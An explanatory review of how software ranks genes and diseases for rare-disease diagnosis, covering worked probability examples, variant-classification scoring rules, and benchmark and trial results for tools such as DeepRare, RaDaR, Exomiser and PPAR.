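Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of a patient's 20,000 genes is causing their disease. The symptoms fit 40 genes equally well, and 100 genes contain a rare, damaging variant. The causal gene is in both groups.

| Information available | Genes still possible | Top guess right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Symptoms | 40 | 2.5% |
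| Variants | 100 | 1% |
| Symptoms and variants | 1.2 on average | 91% |

Each of the 39 wrong genes that fit the symptoms has about a 0.5% chance (99 in 19,999) of also containing a rare, damaging variant, so each patient has an average of about 0.2 wrong genes that meet both criteria (39 × 0.005). In 82% of patients there are none, and the correct gene is the only candidate. In 16% there is one, and a guess between two equal candidates is right half the time, which adds 8 percentage points. Nearly all the other patients have two, which adds another half a percentage point, so the correct gene is chosen in 91% of patients overall.

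Counting genes instead of patients gives a lower figure. For every causal gene that passes both tests, an average of 0.19 non-causal genes also pass, so a gene that passes has an 84% chance of being causal. Multiplying likelihood ratios, as LIRICAL does, also gives 84%.

Symptoms and variants are each weak evidence alone but strong evidence when combined, because they rule out different genes. Other genes that cause similar symptoms usually have no damaging variant in the patient, and most of the patient's damaging variants are in genes unrelated to the symptoms.

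### When the assumptions fail

The 91% depends on three assumptions: that a wrong gene that fits the symptoms is no more or less likely than other wrong genes to have a damaging variant, that sequencing detected the causal variant and filtering kept it, and that the database already links the causal gene to the disease. The table changes one assumption at a time, again with invented numbers.

| What goes wrong | Top guess right |
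|---|---|
| Wrong genes that fit the symptoms are five times as likely as other genes to contain a rare, damaging variant | 64% |
| The laboratory misses the causal variant in 20% of patients | 73% |
| In 25% of patients, no record links the causal gene to the disease | 68% |
| All of the above | 38% |

Independence can fail because some genes are much longer than others and so have more rare variants. If a disease has many long genes, its patients will have more rivals, about one per patient in this example. The error can also go the other way, because healthy people rarely have damaging variants in some genes. If the 39 rivals were half as likely as average to have one, the top guess would be right 95% of the time.

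A missed variant is a bigger problem for a ranker than for a strict filter. When the causal variant is absent from the data, 82% of patients have no gene that passes both tests, so a strict filter returns an empty list, but a ranker still puts a gene first. In the other 18%, at least one wrong gene passes both tests and looks just like a correct answer.

The effect is the same when the causal gene has no known link to the patient's symptoms, because it is missing from the 40 that fit. Animal data, protein networks and searches of recent papers can add some of these missing genes to the list, but they also add wrong ones. Doubling the number of genes that fit from 40 to 80 would double the average number of rivals to the causal gene.

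Ranking genes by symptoms also assumes a single causal gene. Suppose another child is deaf because both her copies of *GJB2* are damaged, and has a prolonged QT interval because one copy of *KCNH2*, a heart-rhythm gene, is damaged. Her symptoms match Jervell and Lange-Nielsen syndrome, so a phenotype-only ranker may well put *KCNQ1* first, although both her copies are normal. Sequencing rules out *KCNQ1*, but each of the two real causes explains only half of her symptoms, so a combined ranker may place both below a gene that matches all her symptoms but has a milder variant. Treccarichi and colleagues point out that single-gene models cannot always represent such blended diseases.

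An analyst who stops at the first good explanation can also miss a second disease. British laboratories may count a confirmed diagnosis as evidence that another variant is harmless. *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) advises caution with that rule if the diagnosis leaves some features unexplained or the patient may have two diseases.

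### Discarding genes or moving them down

Zaripova and colleagues, who propose PhenoKG as a pre-filter, judge it too inaccurate for standalone clinical use. Suppose a hard pre-filter keeps the top 500 of the 20,000 genes, and the causal gene is among them for 90% of patients. Because the filter keeps only 2.5% of genes, about 2.5 of the 99 wrong candidates in the worked example would remain, but the filter would permanently remove the causal gene for one patient in ten.

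PhenoKG's two-link search could not reach the causal gene for 25 of 146 patients. If the search had been used as a hard pre-filter, this alone would have prevented any later step from finding the causal gene in more than 83% of patients.

A soft pre-filter puts the same 2.5 wrong candidates near the top and ranks the others below them. To compare the two, suppose 100 patients have 100 candidates each. For 40 patients, the cause is among the candidates, and the analyst stops on reaching it. For the other 60, the cause is not on the list, so the analyst reads all of it.

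| Method | Candidates read | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8,020 | 40 |
| Soft pre-filter | 6,290 | 40 |
| Hard pre-filter | 240 | 36 |

For the 40 patients with an answer, the soft pre-filter reduces the number of candidates to read from about 50 per patient to 7. Total reading falls by only a fifth because most of it is for patients without an answer.

Compared with the soft version, the hard pre-filter saves about 6,050 readings and loses four diagnoses, or roughly 1,500 readings per lost diagnosis. At five minutes each, that is 126 hours. A hospital should prefer the hard pre-filter only if it would give up a diagnosis to save 126 hours of an analyst's time. For other hospitals the exchange rate is approximately

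readings saved per lost diagnosis = 97.5 × (1 − y) / [y × (1 − r)] + 49

where y is the share of patients whose cause is among the candidates and r is the pre-filter's recall. If every patient had an answer to find, each lost diagnosis would save only 49 readings, about four hours, and discarding genes would be a bad bargain. If only one patient in ten had an answer, the saving would be about 8,800 readings, or 735 hours. Raising the recall to 99% would have a similar effect. The formula keeps the example's 100 candidates and 500 genes, and a different cut-off would change the constants.

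It also assumes that someone would otherwise read everything, but often nobody would. A programme with thousands of unsolved genomes in storage and a few analysts could use the 6,290 readings to cover about 2,600 patients with the hard pre-filter, and find about 940 diagnoses instead of 40 (ignoring the time that confirmation takes). But reading only the first few places of a soft list would do nearly as well and keep the rest available for later. So the case for permanently deleting candidates is weak when the sequencing is already done, and stronger where each extra gene costs money to test, for example in a clinic that can afford to sequence only a few.

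The tenth of patients whom a hard pre-filter misses tend to have unusual symptoms, to be young children whose symptoms are still incomplete, or to have a causal gene about which little is recorded. Ordinary gene panels have probably already failed to diagnose many of them. A soft pre-filter can miss the same patients if analysts always stop at tenth place in the ranking.

### How many points a good match earns

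When a laboratory classifies a variant, it counts a match between the patient's features and the gene's disease as evidence if the symptoms or family history are highly specific for a disease with a single genetic cause. This criterion is called PP4. British laboratories convert evidence into points: 1 for supporting, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong. A variant with 0 to 5 points is classified as uncertain, one with 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more as pathogenic.

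PP4 normally earns 1 point. In the statistical model behind the system, a variant starts with a 10.2% probability of being pathogenic, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. One point raises the probability to 19%, but a variant needs 90% to be classified as likely pathogenic. Durkie and colleagues say that common features such as intellectual disability, or seizures without a specific brain-wave pattern, should never count by themselves. Biesecker and colleagues also consider heart-rhythm disorders unsuitable.

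ClinGen's guidance allows more points when the phenotype strongly suggests one gene. Biesecker and colleagues base the points on diagnostic yield, meaning the share of patients with exactly the same features in whom a comparable test finds the cause in that gene.

| Share of patients explained by the gene | Points |
|---|---|
| about 20% | 1 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 51% | 3 |
| 68% | 4 |
| 82% or more | 5 |

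The recommendations give no phenotype points to a gene that explains less than about 20% of patients. In the worked example, each of the 40 genes explains 2.5%, so even the top-ranked gene would get no points. A gene's phenotype points can also depend on DNA results from other genes. *ERCC6* gets 4 points in a typical Cockayne patient, but 5 if the laboratory has also sequenced *ERCC8* and found no variants, because *ERCC6* is then almost the only possibility.

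The 5-point cap keeps phenotype evidence, even combined with evidence of inheritance in the family, just below the threshold for likely pathogenic. Biesecker and colleagues set the cap because symptoms can implicate a gene but not a particular variant in it. They allow an exception when only coding variants can cause the disease and the laboratory has sequenced the whole coding region. Laboratories once mistook a harmless variant in *CFTR*, the cystic fibrosis gene, for a cause of disease, even though every patient's symptoms fitted perfectly. The variant tended to occur on the same copy of the gene as the actual cause, a six-letter deletion.

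The British rules, set out by Durkie and colleagues, are more cautious than ClinGen's. Sotos syndrome, for example, causes overgrowth, developmental delay and a characteristic face, and about 90% of patients have a variant in *NSD1*. When all these features are present, the British rules give 2 points, whereas ClinGen's table could give 5. With 3 points of other evidence, the same variant would be classed as uncertain in Britain but likely pathogenic under ClinGen's method. The British rules reserve 4 points mostly for patients with a near-conclusive laboratory finding, such as a missing enzyme or a characteristic pattern of chemical marks on the DNA.

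Laboratories already disagree about this kind of evidence. *Phenotypic compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification* cites a comparison of nine laboratories in which PP4 was the criterion they applied least consistently. The successor to the ACMG/AMP rules may help. ClinGen's draft *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile* has a line for how specifically the evidence points to a gene, scored separately from laboratory experiments and predictions about the variant. A ranker's score should not be added as another line, because that would count the same symptoms twice.

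### Conditions that nearly name the gene

For cystinosis, a program that ranks genes by symptoms alone could in principle be right almost every time. *CTNS* is the only gene known to cause the typical disease, and the 4% of patients without a result may have *CTNS* variants that the test missed. Hereditary neuropathy with liability to pressure palsies, in which minor pressure on a nerve causes numbness or weakness, is similar. Durkie and colleagues attribute 100% of cases to *PMP22*. A specialist would rarely need a program to recognise such diseases, but a clinic that has never seen a case might, and it could reasonably use the ranking to decide which test to order first.

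That accuracy depends on a complete examination. The 91–93% figure for Marfan syndrome applies to people who meet the Ghent criteria, a scoring system that covers the heart, eyes and skeleton. Someone who has only a widened aorta could have a fault in any of at least five other genes, and young children with Marfan syndrome often have few of its distinctive features. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* describes giving the stronger weight to patients who met the criteria. If a patient's records were incomplete, the evidence could come from an earlier patient who had the same variant and met the criteria.

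The reasoning can also become circular. If everyone believes that only one gene causes a disease, laboratories may blame harmless variants in that gene, and each mistaken diagnosis will seem to confirm the belief. Biesecker and colleagues think this very unlikely for cystinosis and Marfan syndrome, since they know of no family in which the disease and the gene were inherited separately. They advise scepticism for rarer diseases with few published families.

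Even when the causal gene is almost certain, the causal variant can remain in doubt. In one hypothetical family, a child with typical cystinosis inherits one suspicious *CTNS* variant from the mother and two from the father, both on the same copy of the gene. *CTNS* is almost certainly responsible, but the 96% probability has to be split between the father's two variants. That leaves 48% for each, and neither gets more than 2.5 points from the phenotype.

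### What relatives need to know

Parents usually want to know the chance that their next child will have the same disease, called the recurrence risk. A gene's name is not enough to calculate it. If the deaf girl has two damaged copies of *KCNQ1*, one from each parent, every later child has a 1 in 4 chance of having the disease. A single damaged copy of the same gene can cause a dominant heart-rhythm disorder without deafness. If a child inherited that copy from a parent, each sibling has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it too. If the variant is new in the child, the risk to later children is close to zero, though a parent may have it in some egg or sperm cells. To tell these situations apart, a laboratory has to find the variant and test the parents for it.

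Testing other relatives, known as cascade testing, also starts from a specific variant. Once the laboratory knows the girl's two variants, it can give a clear answer for her brother. Without them, it would have to read his entire *KCNQ1* gene and might find only variants of uncertain significance. Such variants can have anything from a 10% to a 90% chance of being pathogenic, and doctors should not base decisions on them. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75–95% of those that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign.

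A catalogue of known variants won't fill the gap, because many families have a variant that nobody else has. Mighton and colleagues note that 78% of the more than 4 million variants in the public database ClinVar have an entry from only one laboratory, which suggests that most of these have appeared in only one person.

Durkie and colleagues warn that blaming the wrong variant can harm relatives as well as the patient. If the laboratory blamed a harmless variant for the girl's heart condition, a sister without it might stop having heart checks while still at risk.

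## Accuracy tests that use symptoms alone

DeepRare, a language-model agent built in Shanghai, is the strongest evidence so far that a program could diagnose rare diseases from symptoms without an expert's help. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, and Nature published the work in February 2026. In one of their tests, DeepRare ranked the right disease first more often than five experienced doctors did.

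### How DeepRare works and what it scored

A general language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, controls DeepRare and can use more than 40 tools. If a doctor supplies notes, the software first converts them into HPO terms. It then searches the web and medical databases, looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, and collects suggestions from PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, two older programs that match symptoms to diseases. The language model uses all this to draft a list of diseases, then looks each one up and decides whether it fits the patient. If it rejects the whole list, it starts again with a wider search. The user gets a ranked list of five diseases, each with an explanation and links to sources.

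Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with 15 other methods on seven public case collections, using only HPO terms. They also tested it on patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, where privacy rules limited the comparison to models running on local computers. The test sets together cover 2,919 diseases (Nature, 2026). The table gives Recall@1, counted by disease.

| Test set | Source of the cases | Cases | DeepRare | Best other method |
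|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | Reports uploaded by researchers | 624 | 72.6% | 42.5% |
| MyGene2 | Platform for families and doctors | 146 | 72.6% | 45.2% |
| MME | Published papers | 40 | 70.0% | 42.5% |
| HMS | German outpatient clinic | 88 | 57.0% | 47.7% |
| LIRICAL | Published papers | 370 | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| DDD | Gene–disease database | 2,283 | 43.0% | 39.4% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | Boston hospital | 1,875 | 29.2% | 20.0% |
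| Xinhua (not in the average) | Shanghai hospital | 975 | 58.3% | 43.4% |

DeepRare's published average Recall@1 of 57.18% is the plain mean of its scores on seven public datasets, so the 40 MME cases count as much as the 1,875 from Boston. If every case counts equally, DeepRare's Recall@1 is about 44%, and the next best method, the language model DeepSeek-R1 alone, gets about 29%. DeepRare's lead then falls from 24 percentage points to 15, which is still large.

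The biggest set, DDD, consists of disease descriptions rather than patients. Zhao and colleagues downloaded it from Gene2Phenotype, a database in which experts record which genes cause which diseases. DDD's 2,283 records cover 2,150 diseases, so nearly every disease appears only once. DeepRare's lead on this set is under four points.

The Boston set looks more like everyday hospital work. Software extracted its HPO terms from discharge summaries, which also mention surgical complications and unrelated complaints. DeepRare had the right disease in its top five for only 39% of these patients. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, because GPT-4o picked the rare disease from each patient's diagnosis codes, and that disease may not have caused the symptoms in the summary. But a tool for general hospital use would have to handle records like these.

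Much of DeepRare's advantage on some test sets comes from its bank of earlier cases. In a version that used GPT-4o, adding only the search for similar patients raised Recall@1 from 35.5% to 70.0% on RAMEDIS and from 2.5% to 62.5% on MME. It made no difference on the German clinic's patients. Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies of test cases from the bank, but they acknowledge that very similar ones remained. For 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases were missing from the bank, DeepRare still beat DeepSeek-V3 alone, but by 11 points (Recall@1 of 37.3% against 26.1%).

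Patients who went on to exome sequencing were harder than average to diagnose. From symptoms alone, DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 39.9% of 168 such patients at Xinhua and 33.3% of 162 at a children's hospital in Hunan. Adding the exome data raised both figures above 60%.

### The comparison with doctors

Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 Xinhua patients. The doctors could use search engines but no AI, and could list up to five diagnoses per patient. DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 64.4% of patients, compared with an average of 54.6% for the doctors, a difference of about 16 patients. It included the right disease in its top five for 78.5% of patients, compared with 65.6% for the doctors. Zhao and colleagues call DeepRare the first computer model to beat expert doctors at this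 task, but *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* had made a similar claim for PhenoBrain a year earlier.

According to the main text, the doctors saw only the HPO terms that software had extracted from outpatient notes, an average of four per patient at Xinhua. A figure caption instead describes the input as the unprocessed notes, which would have given them more information. A specialist normally examines the patient, asks about relatives and orders tests. The deaf girl's cardiologist, for example, would look at the heart tracing and ask whether anyone in the family had died young. The test left all of that out, so it shows that DeepRare makes better use of a very short description than doctors do, but not which of them would do better in a clinic.

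In a separate check of 366 records, doctors judged the software's extracted terms incorrect in 13.1% of them. This is well below the 58.4% error rate when DeepSeek-V3 extracted the terms directly. In one record, the software had turned "autoinflammatory syndrome" into "sepsis", an error that a doctor with the patient in the room could correct.

Zhao and colleagues removed 37 of their 200 patients because the doctors thought their notes contained too little information. This made the task easier for both DeepRare and the doctors, so it probably doesn't explain DeepRare's lead, but it inflates both scores. If both had missed all 37, Recall@1 would have been about 52% for DeepRare and about 45% for the doctors. Clinics have to deal with such patients too, usually by seeing them again.

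In DeepRare's evaluation, GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the correct diagnosis. Its instructions asked for the rank of the correct disease but did not specify how close a match had to be, so a broad or neighbouring disease name might have passed. Another benchmark, RareArena, offers some reassurance. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's marking of first answers there agreed with two clinicians at kappa values of 0.95 and 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.89. But RareArena's instructions, unlike DeepRare's, defined what counted as an exact or a broader match.

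DeepRare also had 95.4% agreement with experts, but this figure measures the quality of its references rather than the accuracy of its diagnoses. Ten specialists checked the references in 180 of its outputs and judged whether each source was reliable and relevant to the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can come with genuine, relevant references, and this must happen often if the program is right about half the time but 95% of its references are accurate.

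### Two hundred failures

Zhao and colleagues also examined 200 randomly chosen cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. Three specialists sorted these errors by cause.

| Cause of the failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave too much or too little weight to some findings | 82 | 41.0% |
| Chose a clinical mimic, which looks the same but has a different molecular cause | 77 | 38.5% |
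| Chose a different disease with a related cause | 31 | 15.5% |
| Got a fact wrong | 5 | 2.5% |
| Misused evidence it had found | 5 | 2.5% |

A longer list of symptoms does not always help. One mimic case had 28 HPO terms, including joined eyebrows, long eyelashes, a short nose and slow growth before birth. DeepRare's answer was Cornelia de Lange syndrome, but the patient had a disorder of the gene *CTCF*. The reviewers thought this was the most astute answer possible from the symptoms, and that only a molecular test could have found the right one.

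In another case, a newborn died with a very high level of ammonia in the blood. DeepRare ranked ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency first, but the baby had carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency. Both diseases block the pathway that removes ammonia. A urine test for orotic acid often tells them apart, but nobody had supplied a result. The difference matters for the parents' next child, because the first disease is X-linked and the second is recessive.

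The 38.5% share of failures probably understates the problem of mimics. The right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five in about 42% of its 6,401 test cases, so mimics account for roughly one case in six overall. This excludes patients for whom a mimic came first and the right disease second, because the specialists did not count these cases as failures.

Some of the weighing errors look avoidable. One patient's HPO terms included the correct diagnosis, "focal segmental glomerulosclerosis" (scarring of the kidney's filters), but DeepRare ranked a form of scleroderma first. A stronger language model should make fewer mistakes like this. Zhao and colleagues tried five models at the centre of DeepRare, and the average Recall@1 ranged from 50.4% to 57.2%. But all five date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are several generations ahead. These newer models might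 remove much of the 41%, but they can't do much about the mimics without more information about the patient.

### Why another study ranked the programs in the opposite order

In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, published in the European Journal of Human Genetics, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models, four general and three medical, with an older program, Exomiser. They gave every tool the same 5,213 published case reports, with the patients' features coded as HPO terms and no variants included. The best language model ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, and Exomiser did so in 35.5%.

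Some of the researchers have a stake in the result. Damian Smedley and Julius Jacobsen are listed first on a 2015 paper describing Exomiser, and Peter Robinson, listed last on the new study, led the paper that introduced LIRICAL. Zhao and colleagues have a similar stake in DeepRare. However, the studies disagree for more ordinary reasons.

The two studies agree fairly well about language models working alone. General models had an average Recall@1 of 25% to 33% in Zhao and colleagues' test, close to the 23.6% in Reese and colleagues'. The studies differ in the older programs they tested on symptoms. Zhao and colleagues tested PhenoBrain (26.8%) and PubCaseFinder (22.8%) this way, but used Exomiser only for patients with exome data. They never compared DeepRare with Exomiser or LIRICAL on symptoms alone.

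The paper's data also don't fully support its conclusion that language models consistently outperform older programs. PhenoBrain, one of the older programs, had a slightly higher average Recall@1 than GPT-4o, and its average Recall@5 of 53.1% was higher than that of any language model working alone. DeepRare scored higher than all of them, but it uses PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder as tools, so its accuracy comes partly from them.

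Accuracy also depends on the choice of cases. Reese and colleagues used published reports, which tend to describe clear examples. These were coded in the same vocabulary as the disease records that Exomiser searches, and some of those records may draw on the same reports. The Boston discharge summaries are much messier. On those, PhenoBrain's Recall@1 fell to 8.1% and PubCaseFinder's to 1.1%, while general language models got 11% to 15%. A language model may be better at ignoring irrelevant terms than a program that scores every term it receives.

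In a third comparison, Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of program on Reese and colleagues' cases and on RareBench, the benchmark that supplied four of the sets in DeepRare's table. Their own language model, RaDaR, had the best Recall@5 on the Reese cases, at 48.2%, ahead of Exomiser and LIRICAL. On RareBench, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b led with 55.0%, followed by RaDaR with 53.9%. However, LIRICAL had a higher Recall@1 than every language model on RareBench. On these results, the better kind of program for a hospital depends on which older program it considers, how tidy its records are, and whether its doctors would read one suggestion or five.

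None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The general models in Zhao and colleagues' comparison came out between May 2024 and February 2025, so newer models may have closed the gap that Reese and colleagues' title describes.

*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, could list the genes and typical features of 10,892 rare diseases. GPT-4 and Claude recalled more than 60% of the recorded genes but often missed the precise features. When LIRICAL diagnosed 8,000 patients using the models' lists instead of expert-made ones, it ranked diseases nearly as well. The models' own diagnoses were much less accurate. This suggests that the older models had learned a good deal that they did not use well when asked for a diagnosis. That fits the large gain Nguyen and colleagues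 got on published cases by giving a model a diagnostic procedure and databases.

### Ranking genes instead of diseases

All the scores so far count a hit when a program names the right disease. Other studies count a hit only when it names the right gene, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. A program that answers "Bardet–Biedl syndrome" may have the right disease without having identified which of its many genes is responsible. A program can also find the right gene without identifying the right disease, because one gene can cause several diseases. For a boy with a variant in *FGFR1*, DeepRare's first four suggestions were all diseases of that gene, which a program that ranks genes would list only once.

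The marking can hide this difference. The reference answer for the kidney patient above lists focal segmental glomerulosclerosis 1 through 9 as a single answer. These numbered forms have different genetic causes, so a program could have earned full credit without identifying the gene.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested Exomiser without variants on 2,000 cases, checking whether it ranked the causal gene first among about 20,000. The paper warns against comparing the result directly with language models' disease scores, and gives scoring by gene as one reason its result differs from that of Reese and colleagues.

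Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tested how well models ranked both diseases and genes from the same notes. They used open models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and gave them no extra training. In two set-ups, they prompted the models to work through five questions, as a clinician might, and let them retrieve entries from HPO and OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases. On 220 real notes from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the better set-up, ranked the right disease in its top ten for 35.0% of patients but the right gene for only 25.9%. On 5,980 notes that GPT-4 had written from coded cases, the figures were about 38% for diseases and 42% for genes.

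The prompting greatly improved results on the artificial notes, where the same model had found the right gene in only 11.7% of cases without help. On the real notes, accuracy for diseases depended on the order of the steps. It was 35.0% when the model reasoned before searching, 28.2% when it searched first, and 29.6% without help. Wu and colleagues think that long, cluttered notes misdirect the search when it comes first.

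*A clinical knowledge graph-based framework to prioritize candidate genes for facilitating diagnosis* (Gnanaolivu, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) also reports lower scores for real patients than for tidy test cases. The researchers built PPAR, a program that ranks genes from symptoms alone. It scores 19,231 genes by how close they are to the patient's HPO terms in a large knowledge graph. They tested it against four similar programs on 229 diagnosed patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States and 1,049 cases from the British DDD project. The table shows how often the causal gene was in the top ten.

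| Program | Mayo Clinic patients | DDD cases |
|---|---|---|
| PPAR | 27% | 82–85% |
| CADA | 13% | 70% |
| PCAN | 11% | 76% |
| Phen2Gene | 4% | 70% |
| GADO | 1% | 2% |

Gnanaolivu and colleagues give PPAR's DDD result as 85% in their summary but 82% in their results section. PPAR ranked the correct gene first in 11% of the Mayo Clinic cases and 70% of the DDD cases.

They attribute the gap to the programs' databases, which already included the DDD project's findings when the test was run. The DDD cases also averaged 22 HPO terms, compared with eight for the Mayo patients.

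The DDD project's 27% yield came to only about 300 diagnosed children, far fewer than 1,049. Gnanaolivu and colleagues also removed 47 cases that had exactly the same gene and HPO terms as another case, which would be very unlikely among real children. Most of these "cases" are therefore probably entries from the project's catalogue of genes and diseases, like the DDD records in DeepRare's test. If so, the 85% mainly measures how well PPAR can look up facts it already contains.

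The 27% figure is a better guide to the accuracy a hospital would get, although Gnanaolivu and colleagues used five of the Mayo patients to tune the program. It is far above chance, since ten genes picked at random from 19,231 would include the right one about 0.05% of the time. But using the top-ten list as a strict pre-filter would have discarded the causal gene for nearly three-quarters of the patients.

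Language models look better in tests with shorter candidate lists. Kafkas and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon 180B to rank lists of 5 to 100 genes and found that language models did as well as the methods within Exomiser, or better. They chose these lengths because filtering a family's DNA data typically leaves up to about 70 candidates. However, their lists always included the causal gene, which may be missing from a real family's list. The other genes were random, and a random gene is often easy to rule out because it has no known connection to any symptom.

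The oldest of those models are now very dated. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4, the best model tested, had the right gene in its top 50 for an average of 17.0% of cases when it had to name genes without being given a list. Their own figure of 42.1% for the top ten comes from different cases, so the comparison is inexact, but it clearly points to improvement.

### Full clinical notes and a trial with doctors

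Chen and colleagues trained RaDaR to read notes directly. They started from an open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 artificial ones. For each artificial case, they simulated a patient's symptoms from a catalogued disease, much as SHEPHERD's developers did, and had GPT-4o write them up as a patient's story. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied the worked reasoning. In a second stage, they trained RaDaR to prefer lines of reasoning that had led to the right disease.

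Chen and colleagues then tested RaDaR on patients from Chinese hospitals and measured Recall@5. They cut off each record before the first mention of the diagnosis. They also tested RaDaR on HPO terms alone, and ran their own copy of DeepRare on the same patients. The DeepRare column is calculated from the differences they report.

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, terms only | DeepRare |
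|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union, Beijing | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu, Beijing | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing, Xi'an | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR does far better than DeepRare when it reads the notes. When it gets only the terms extracted from them, the two are about level, and DeepRare is ahead at two of the three hospitals. Most of RaDaR's advantage therefore comes from the notes. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in extracting the terms and to detail that the terms leave out. Yang and colleagues also point to missing detail in their work on RareSeek-R1.

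DeepRare's scores here are also much lower than the 74.4% Recall@5 that Zhao and colleagues reported for Xinhua patients. This is weak evidence against DeepRare, because Chen and colleagues were promoting a competitor and ran DeepRare without PubCaseFinder, which was offline at the time, and with only part of the case bank. Still, it is the only test here of DeepRare by people who did not build it, and a hospital that installed it might lack the same resources.

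RareArena shows how much the test results in full notes can add to accuracy. When the case descriptions stopped before any diagnostic tests, RaDaR ranked the right disease in its top five for 42.5% of cases. When the descriptions continued up to the final diagnosis, and so included decisive test results, it did so for 70.3%. The two sets of cases are not identical, so the difference is only a rough measure of what the tests contributed.

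Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR could have helped doctors reach the diagnosis sooner. They took 113 patients whose doctors had needed several visits to suspect the right disease, and ran RaDaR on the records as they stood after each visit. In 61.1% of patients, its list of up to ten diseases included the right one before the doctors recorded it. The average lead was 1.9 months (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.2). Only about a third of these patients had a genetic disease. All of them eventually got a diagnosis, so the study cannot show how often RaDaR would point doctors to the wrong disease in patients who are never diagnosed.

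A randomised trial of RaDaR comes closer to actual use. It recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 finished. Each diagnosed five real cases, first unaided and then with help. One group could search the internet but not use any language model, and the other could use both the internet and RaDaR. Unaided, the doctors got 12% to 13% of the cases right. With help, accuracy rose to 28.0% in the internet-only group and 49.4% in the RaDaR group. Both groups spent just under four minutes on each case. The doctors were mostly young, with a median of four years' experience, and the trial didn't test whether an ordinary chatbot would have helped as much.

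RaDaR also made doctors more confident in their mistakes. After a wrong diagnosis, doctors in the RaDaR group rated their confidence as high or very high 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. About half of the RaDaR group's diagnoses were wrong, so doctors in that group were confident in the wrong disease in roughly one case in three, versus about one in five in the internet group. Chen and colleagues call for safeguards against this before anyone deploys the model.

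## Accuracy tests that add the patient's DNA variants

Tests that score the same patients with and without one kind of data give the clearest evidence of what DNA variants add. The largest, reported by Jacobsen, Kelly and colleagues (2022) in *Phenotype-driven approaches to enhance variant prioritization and diagnosis of rare disease*, used Exomiser on 4,877 diagnosed patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme. Exomiser ranked the right answer first for 33% of patients using its variant score alone, 55% using its phenotype score alone, and 82% using the combined score.

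The patients' diagnoses involved 1,315 genes and covered every major branch of rare disease. Their doctors had recorded a median of only four HPO terms per patient, so the 82% did not depend on unusually detailed descriptions.

### Why the 55% is not a score for symptoms alone

Exomiser gives a phenotype score only to genes that still contain a variant after filtering (Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues, 2020, *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization*). So the 55% almost certainly comes from ordering a shortlist already narrowed using the DNA data, which is much easier than ordering all 20,000 genes.

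If 200 genes match a patient's symptoms better than the causal gene does, a phenotype-only ranker puts the causal gene 201st. If filtering by the patient's DNA variants leaves 100 genes, about one of those 200 better matches remains, so the causal gene ranks about second. It ranks first in 37% of such patients, although the symptom matching has not changed.

*One Score, Two Decisions* reports that, without that help, Exomiser ranked the causal gene first in 21.2% of cases of the less rare diseases and 13.3% of cases of the rarest ones. These patients were not the ones behind the 55% figure, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of filtering.

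The 33% also benefits from filtering, including any data from relatives. The rise from 55% to 82% therefore measures only what the variant score adds to a filtered list, and the DNA data as a whole must contribute more than those 27 percentage points. DeepRare's symptom-only results used no DNA data, even for filtering. Adding exomes raised its Recall@1 for diseases by about 30 points, to 69.1% in one hospital and 63.6% in the other.

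### How many candidates an analyst still has to read

A high recall is less useful if the analyst has to read a long list to get it. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of the selected candidates that are correct. They tried a different cut-off for each score:

| Candidates selected | Diagnoses found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Variant score of at least 0.8 | 92% | 4% |
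| Phenotype score of at least 0.6 | 80% | 15% |
| Combined score of at least 0.7 | 89% | 15% |
| Top five by combined score | 92% | 18% |

A precision of 4% means about 25 variants to review per patient. Reviewing only the top five finds just as many diagnoses with a fifth of the work. Precision for the top five is 18%, close to the maximum of 20% for a list of five with one right answer.

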